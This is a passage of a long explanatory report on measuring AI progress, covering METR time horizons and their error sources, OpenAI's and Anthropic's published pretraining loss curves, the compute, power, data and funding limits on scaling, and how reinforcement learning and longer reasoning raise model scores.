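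The cause is also less certain than the timing suggests. In its earlier study, Epoch AI dated the change in ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and the change in METR's horizons to October. These dates are imprecise, so the April estimate may be wrong. Some other improvement may also have contributed.

WeirdML was the exception. Models kept improving on it, but a single straight line predicted their scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so the model can't run and fix its code as often as necessary, the way recent agents do. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The second explanation is that Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect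 even if there was one.

If the first explanation is correct, part of the acceleration comes from practice at a particular way of working, and people who use models under other conditions will see less of it. If the second is correct, WeirdML is no evidence against a general speed-up. More results from new models would do little to show which is correct because the gap is in the early data, so someone would have to test more of the older models.

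### Errors in the time horizons

Time horizon estimates for individual models can be uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was near the limit of what the task suite could measure, and there were few tasks long enough to locate the point at which it failed half the time.

A research note from METR (2026) shows how much the estimate then depended on a few tasks. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. METR thinks these scores are probably legitimate, and not a result of the model having seen the answers in training, since it does well on similar tasks elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model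 on any of the public tasks.

In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because METR fits one S-shaped curve to all of a model's results. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Most of the reasonable alternative methods METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons. The new estimates generally stayed within the published intervals, but that is partly because the intervals are wide.

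The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR's rough correction lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

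*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, but people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the recorded times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

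The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes one that can't be tested with the public data, which is that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, their times would make hard tasks look shorter than they are, so the latest models would be better than they appear and the true growth would be faster.

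So the "27 hours" estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, while the finding that horizons double every few months is much more secure. Even Fithian, whose own method considerably changes several models' horizons, does not dispute that growth has been exponential. But his defence, like ErnestScribbler's, applies only to this kind of task.

### Tidy tasks, code and mathematics

Unlike most jobs, METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that can score the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the use of the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had called the benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

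METR agrees with much of this criticism. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than economically valuable work, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's 8-hour day. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of scoring it automatically. A colleague may still refuse to use a program that passes its tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, likewise finds that the task lengths extrapolated from the chart are many times longer than those AI completes inside OpenAI and Google.

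METR defends the tidy tasks as fair to people and agents with no background in them. That is reasonable for comparing models. Finding out which jobs a model can do requires a different test, and the doubling time helps only if performance on messy work improves at a similar rate.

METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside its main task suite, although the time horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. But Fithian cites a METR study in which the time humans needed was a poor guide to whether AI could answer questions about videos, and later work by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of paid tasks. Where longer tasks are not reliably harder for AI, a time horizon means very little, even if it is measured accurately.

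Epoch AI's three metrics that show acceleration have the same weakness, since they are concentrated in programming and mathematics. All three also use data from the same leading models. Their agreement is therefore less convincing than it would be if one of them measured, say, legal advice or project management. Epoch AI itself says the acceleration may be less general than its headline figures suggest.

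METR's November update partly filled this gap by adding tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of forecasts of rapid change, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

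Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they have not found judgement that matches the models' programming ability. Models are improving in both areas from very different starting points. A model that can carry out 27 hours of a programmer's work, or more than three working days, cannot yet design one test that METR would want to run.

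## Pretraining loss and the supply of compute, data and money

METR and Epoch AI test finished models, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better base models. This was disputed in 2024, when reporters wrote that gains from pretraining had stalled. Outsiders had very little data on base models until late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining losses. OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4 and then fell quickly in 2026. How much further it falls will depend largely on how much more computing power, text and money the labs can get.

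### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. He had hesitated because competitors can see from the numbers where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, adds the abilities Pachocki links to each.

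| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-open mathematical problems |
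| Still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

The probabilities follow from the losses. A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or 40%, where "typical" means the geometric mean over all tokens. At 0.76 it is 47%. That looks like a small gain, but it compounds, because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 100 tokens, the better model makes the true text more likely by a factor of

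$$e^{(0.91-0.76)\times 100} = e^{15} \approx 3.3 \text{ million}$$

This suggests that the model improves more on difficult tokens than the average implies, though not that it becomes three million times more capable. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second use of a variable's name. If four tokens in five were already near certain, the whole average fall of 0.15 would have to come from the remaining fifth, where the programmer had to decide something, like which function to call. The loss on those tokens would drop by 0.75, and the model's probability for them would roughly double.

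The range Pachocki is waiting for includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A model with that loss is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

### The bend in February 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

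The second line covers only about nine months, so the cause of the break matters a great deal. OpenAI may have found a faster way to improve its base models that it can keep using. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI may instead have been catching up after a delay. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI would then have had far more computing power than its last successful large run had used, and could make several quick increases in scale. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra allow time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises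 METR for leaving it out.

I​f gw is right, the slow line and the fast line are both misleading. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. The three rates give very different dates for Pachocki's next range:

| Rate of fall | Basis | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year | METR's line up to early 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
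| 0.058 a year | Average since GPT-3.5 | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 0.156 a year | METR's line since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |

The catch-up account seems more likely, because the flat stretch before the break is so odd. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Some of the models in between had much the same base. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, so comparing them adds hardly any new information about pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, the large model that disappointed OpenAI's staff. With a loss of about 0.876, it was a real improvement in pretraining, but OpenAI did not build on it for long.

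But if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, catching up can't be the only cause, because by then OpenAI would have used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power.

If base models began improving seven times as fast at the bend, the broad indices of ability might be expected to show a sharp break too, but they don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from Kinniment, Shetty and a colleague that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. They published it on 5 December in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question. A model could therefore become much better at single predictions without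 gaining as much from a long chain of them, or the reverse. The hypothesis would also fit the years before 2026, when scores rose quickly and loss hardly moved.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan answered with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Anthropic had at least one flat stretch too. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released over about eight months, have nearly the same loss. This flat stretch is weak evidence about Anthropic's pretraining as a whole, because a company may keep one base model in its mid-priced product while it trains a larger one.

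Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because a lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had proposed using loss as a limit on development, and Kaplan has three reservations about that. They also affect what an outsider can learn about progress from loss curves.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

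A lab can also change a model's perplexity without making the model better or worse, by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. When the correct token contains a Z, the model assigns it a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's perplexity is infinite however capable it is. No lab would do anything so crude, but outsiders would find subtler changes hard to spot.

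Kaplan still worries that if labs agreed to a limit on loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain ability. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Nobody has imposed a limit so far, which makes the published loss curves more trustworthy than later ones might be. OpenAI had little reason to distort a number it used only for its own research.

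### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

The sample's small size matters less than its narrowness. Every model had to predict the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them, and much of that effect cancels out when models are compared. But all of the text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite problem, that researchers usually report perplexity on one large body of text that mixes many kinds of language, and introduces a benchmark that covers 546 domains.

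Ord has objected to the use of code in particular, because labs now emphasize it more in training. A model that has read more code will predict code better, even if it has learned nothing more about law or chemistry. Raschka, who reads the data as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, cites deciding how much code to include as an example of the dull work behind some of the gains. For much the same reason as Ord, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset, since they had trained the models on different data. OpenAI's models may have a further advantage if earlier OpenAI models wrote part of the code in the test.

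Ivanov's study is the best available check on this objection. It covers 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models on three collections of text: web pages, code, and miscellaneous material. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so they could not have memorised it. Losses on the three collections were closely correlated, and using code instead of web text barely changed the results. A straight-line formula based on loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores.

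This is good evidence that code loss is a fair stand-in for loss in general, but it only partly answers Ord. Each of Ivanov's collections combined three datasets, while OpenAI used a single source, and individual datasets did not always agree as closely as the collections did. Ivanov also tested other companies' models, and OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than those companies did.

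The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new one produced 10% fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal only $0.904 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ per old token. GPT-4o would then have been a large improvement on GPT-4, and the long plateau would be partly due to the change of tokenizer. By hiding progress in 2024, the error would make the bend look sharper than it was, but it could not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting all losses so that the choice of tokenizer did not affect them, and OpenAI could resolve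 the uncertainty by publishing its figures in the same form.

These objections make the sevenfold ratio doubtful, since the slow rate used to calculate it could easily be too low, but none of them makes it likely that the recent fall is imaginary.

The evidence linking losses to abilities is weaker. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki matched them up afterwards, and by then the models had also been through very different amounts of reinforcement learning. The model at 0.76 solved hard mathematical problems, but we can't conclude from its loss alone that a model at 0.80 with better training would have failed. Pachocki names no abilities in his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, so almost any impressive result could count as confirming it. According to 杨, he thinks people do not yet have tests for what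 might appear there. Loss can therefore help to forecast when base models will reach a certain level, but not what they will be able to do at that level.

### What the next step would cost

Raschka would like OpenAI's chart to show training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. The lack of compute figures is the most important gap in the published data, because without them outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's loss fell in 2026 because its methods improved or because it used far more compute.

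The other missing number is $E$, the floor on loss in the standard scaling formula. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows its value, though much depends on it. The table below shows how many times more compute each fall in loss would take, assuming unchanged methods and the same round exponents of one third as before.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times | 3 times |
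| 0.50 | 15 times | 7 times |
| 0.65 | 170 times | 430 times |

OpenAI could afford the next step if the floor is 0.30 or 0.50, but if it is 0.65, more compute alone would not get OpenAI there for many years. That may matter less if Pachocki is right that near the floor even a tiny fall in loss would bring a large gain in intelligence. His view is plausible, because what is left to learn at that stage would be the hardest material, but nobody has been close enough to a known floor to test it.

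Better methods reduce these multiples. Patel and Han measured this effect on a small scale for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ calculations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, together they improved efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

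The largest training runs use hundreds of millions of times more compute than these experiments, and gains at one scale often shrink or grow at another. The frontier labs also have private methods. Even so, the result suggests that filtering and selecting text has improved pretraining more than changes to the network have. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI models contributing some of the ideas. If that happens, the labs could lower loss much faster than their spending alone would allow.

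### Chips and electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum comment, predicted that the trend would last until 2026, when individual AI companies would have campuses drawing a gigawatt, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas.

A rough calculation shows what such a site can do. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt supports 500,000 of them. A current Nvidia chip can perform about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Four months of training at 40% of that speed gives

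$$500{,}000 \times 2.5\times10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5\times10^{27}$$

calculations. To keep quadrupling, a lab would need 16 times as much two years later. Chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year, so the power for a single training run would have to grow 2.9-fold annually, from 1 gigawatt to roughly 8. That is the output of about eight large nuclear reactors.

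In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged that a single campus could plausibly draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by the end of the decade. On the present trend, a lab would need 5 gigawatts by about the middle of 2028. Epoch AI expected that spreading a run over several sites would raise the limit considerably, though the lab would have to move huge amounts of data between them. It concluded that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ calculations would probably be possible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. A lab that started with a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ calculations in 2026 and quadrupled the size each year would reach that level in 2029.

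Electricity is scarce mainly because new supply takes so long to build. At $60 a megawatt-hour, running a gigawatt for a year costs around half a billion dollars, which is little compared with the cost of the chips it powers. A lab would pay double, but paying more can't get a transmission line built in six months. Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site, which works until turbines also run short.

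Memory also limits model size. To answer users quickly, a company needs to keep all of a model's parameters in the fast memory of a group of closely linked chips. An Nvidia 72-chip rack holds around 13.5 terabytes, enough for a model of 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, with some left for users' text. A lab can train a model too large for its hardware to serve cheaply, but it will struggle to sell that model, and reinforcement learning will be slow because the model has to generate so many attempts.

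*I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a forum post, estimates that hardware will allow models of about 10 trillion parameters in 2026 and perhaps 240 trillion in 2028. The 2028 figure is best read as an upper bound, because it depends on suppliers delivering new systems on time and on labs having the compute to train models of that size. But the estimate suggests that memory will become less of an obstacle and electricity more of one.

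### Text

Training compute and training text have to grow together. A rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' work is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. A run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ calculations would then need about 130 trillion tokens, and each quadrupling of compute would double the number of tokens needed.

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects that labs will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At the rate above, one run would need 260 trillion tokens in 2027 and 520 trillion in 2028. Many current models activate only part of the network for each token and may need even more text per active parameter, which would exhaust the stock sooner.

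Pretraining could continue for some time after labs run out of new text. Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model can be trained on the same text up to four times with almost the same benefit as training on new text. Further repetition helps less and less, until it adds nothing. Using 300 trillion tokens four times would last until about 2029. Labs can also license private archives, transcribe video, or choose their text more carefully. Patel and Han found the largest gains from choosing text more carefully.

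Synthetic data, text that models write for training, is the most open-ended source and the hardest to judge. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer features of human writing and eventually produce nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues then found that this collapse does not occur if the synthetic text is added to the human text instead of replacing it. But a model that avoids collapse does not necessarily learn anything new. Learning something new from synthetic data is easiest in code and mathematics. A lab can have a model write a million programs, run them, and keep those that work, which adds information the model did not have. History and management have no comparable filter, so a shortage of text would probably hold back those subjects first, even while loss on OpenAI's code kept falling.

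### Money

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion to $12 billion a year. Eight gigawatts would cost $80 billion to $96 billion a year.

The labs' revenue is now of the same order. Willison (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) had reached $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May. OpenAI's was over $40 billion, up 35% in the quarter to date. Anthropic expected its third quarter to be profitable. These sums have grown very fast. According to Willison, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations. A four-month run on a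 gigawatt campus would use at least 50 times as many.

Revenue on this scale can pay for a gigawatt or two but not yet for eight, especially as the same chips have to serve customers and run experiments. The difference has to come from investors and lenders, or from cloud companies that build data centres and rent them out. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 matters because a company whose share price drops by a quarter raises a quarter less by selling the same number of shares, and lenders tend to become more cautious at the same time. Sites due to open in 2027 mostly have their funding already, so the danger is to the sites that companies would need to order now for the models of 2028 and 2029.

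The Financial Times story also reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. If that continues, labs will find it harder to justify much larger base models, although they can recover some of the cost by using a large model to train smaller ones.

Electricity is the input most likely to run short first, probably in 2028, if the labs try to keep quadrupling their training compute. Money would run short first if investors stayed away for a year or more, because companies would then cancel sites before they needed a grid connection. New text is already becoming scarce, but labs have several ways to make it go further, and they have no comparable substitute for power. A power shortage would slow compute growth to perhaps a doubling each year. Loss would keep falling, but more of the improvement would have to come from better methods.

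## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but in that time its models learned to complete programming tasks that take a skilled person hours. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning (RL) and the shift to reasoning models.

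### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the training program gives a model the same maths problem eight times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the eight attempts differ. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and scores it 1 or 0. Two attempts are right and six are wrong.

A common way to use these scores is group-relative scoring, which researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt $i$ has score $r_i$, its advantage is

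$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets $(1-0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The training program shifts the weights to make the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. A cap limits how much a single batch can change any token's probability.

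Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct attempt along with the step that solved the problem. Over many thousands of problems the effect mostly cancels out, because pointless detours turn up about as often in incorrect attempts.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
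| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The weights do not change, even though the lab has paid for eight attempts. The same happens when all eight succeed.

A model that solves a problem 25% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 10% of groups. At a 1% success rate, that rises to 92%. RL of this kind therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes, which is one reason it works better on a stronger base model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results by leaving out groups with identical scores and by permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90%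 of the time. Versions with and without division by the standard deviation performed about equally well.

### From GPT-4o to o3

The cleanest evidence that this stage matters comes from OpenAI models with nearly the same pretraining loss. oaoage lists the scores Kaplan used to make this point. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports. Epoch AI's ECI gives similar results.

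| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, so an 18-point gain would have taken three years at that rate, but OpenAI achieved it in 11 months. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base model but no comparable reinforcement learning, improved on GPT-4o by only about half as much as o3 did.

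Comparing GPT-4o with o3 doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training and o3 also writes far more before it answers. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL, which seems right, since long chains of reasoning would have been much less useful without it.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without any worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. According to Khatri and colleagues, this training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining.

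Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models improve by 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0) when the loss of their base models stays the same. That is about half the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving overall. The estimate includes everything after pretraining, such as longer answers and better worked examples, so RL's own share must be smaller.

It is less clear whether RL keeps speeding up progress or sped it up only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that progress roughly doubled in speed once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. Starting large-scale RL could explain both speed-ups, if Anthropic started later. Epoch AI's scores fit this reasonably well. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic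 had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so this explanation works only if its RL stayed fairly small for months afterwards. The popular alternative is that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

### More computation for each answer

A lab can also improve results without any training, by letting the model compute for longer. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used in answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread them. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a steady rise means that

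$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is the compute and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. If $b$ is 15 percentage points (an invented figure), going from 40% to 55% takes 10 times the compute, and going to 70% takes 100 times. The formula must fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Repeated attempts show how such a curve can arise. If a model solves some of a benchmark's tasks once in 10 attempts, others once in 100 and others once in 1,000, each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve the next group. If the groups are equally large, accuracy rises by the same amount each time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports something close to this. An open model solved 15.9% of a set of real software repairs in one attempt, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and a program picked out any that worked. That is about 17 percentage points for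 each tenfold increase in attempts, or 5 for each doubling.

Without a checker, the software needs another way to choose between answers, such as a majority vote. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 71% to 86.7% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. Voting works there because wrong answers tend to vary, which leaves the correct answer as the most common one. It fails when the model makes the same mistake in most attempts, and it can't be used on essays because they don't have a single final answer to count.

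A reasoning model mostly uses the extra compute within one attempt, to check a result or abandon an approach. RL makes those steps useful, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 can't be divided neatly between training and longer answers.

OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend much more computation on each answer than the standard versions, give some idea of how much more a model that already reasons can gain this way. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro versions of GPT-5, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 beat the standard ones by 0.3, 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points. Each gap is within the margin of error, but all four are in the same direction. Three points is worth two or three months of progress at the recent rate, but the user has to pay for the extra computation with every question, whereas the lab pays for a gain from training only once.

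### What more training compute brings

The amount of information in each attempt puts one limit on RL. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in a score is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In pretraining, every token supplies a signal. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.1 bits a token, so a file of 30,000 tokens contains some 33,000 bits that the model could not predict. An RL attempt of the same length yields at most one bit. This comparison somewhat understates the value of RL, because many of the 33,000 bits concern details such as variable names, while the RL result records whether the program works.

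Reinforcement learning gets even less feedback per hour of work when tasks are long. If each attempt takes an agent three hours, a group of eight attempts takes 24 agent-hours and yields at most eight bits of feedback, one for each pass-or-fail verdict. The training program then applies each verdict to thousands of actions, including mistakes that the agent later corrected. Labs can score intermediate steps, such as each test that a program passes, but someone has to define those steps. Even on maths problems, Khatri and colleagues found that allowing up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to better results in the end.

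Their study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, was the first large one to ask how RL performance grows with compute. They fitted the share of problems solved, $R$, with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting level, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ the steepness. If $B$ is 2, the model reaches 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times. So with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, more compute soon adds little. Pretraining loss also has a limit, but approaches it much more slowly.

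Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling can change. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth as much RL compute. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so a lab that compares methods only in short runs can easily choose the wrong one.

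All these predictions concerned unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predictions also hold beyond that collection. The researchers fitted curves to two RL runs and continued both to nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were accurate on maths but less reliable on coding and planning. The run trained on maths alone kept improving with the logarithm of compute, while the run trained on maths and code began to level off. An S-curve and a straight line against log compute had looked almost the same over the fitted range, so a lab may not be able to predict a plateau before reaching it.

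Compute for RL has also grown at a rate that labs can't sustain. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3, which scored 4 to 7 points higher, depending on the index. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. One tenfold increase would raise that to 37.5%, and a second would raise it to 375%.

### New abilities or steadier old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model abilities its base model lacked, or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most experiments rely on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. One argument is that if the base model can solve a problem at least once in a thousand tries, RL did not create the ability.

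In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues questioned whether RL gives models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. Their RL-trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

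A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, because it favours a method that doesn't work on that problem. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

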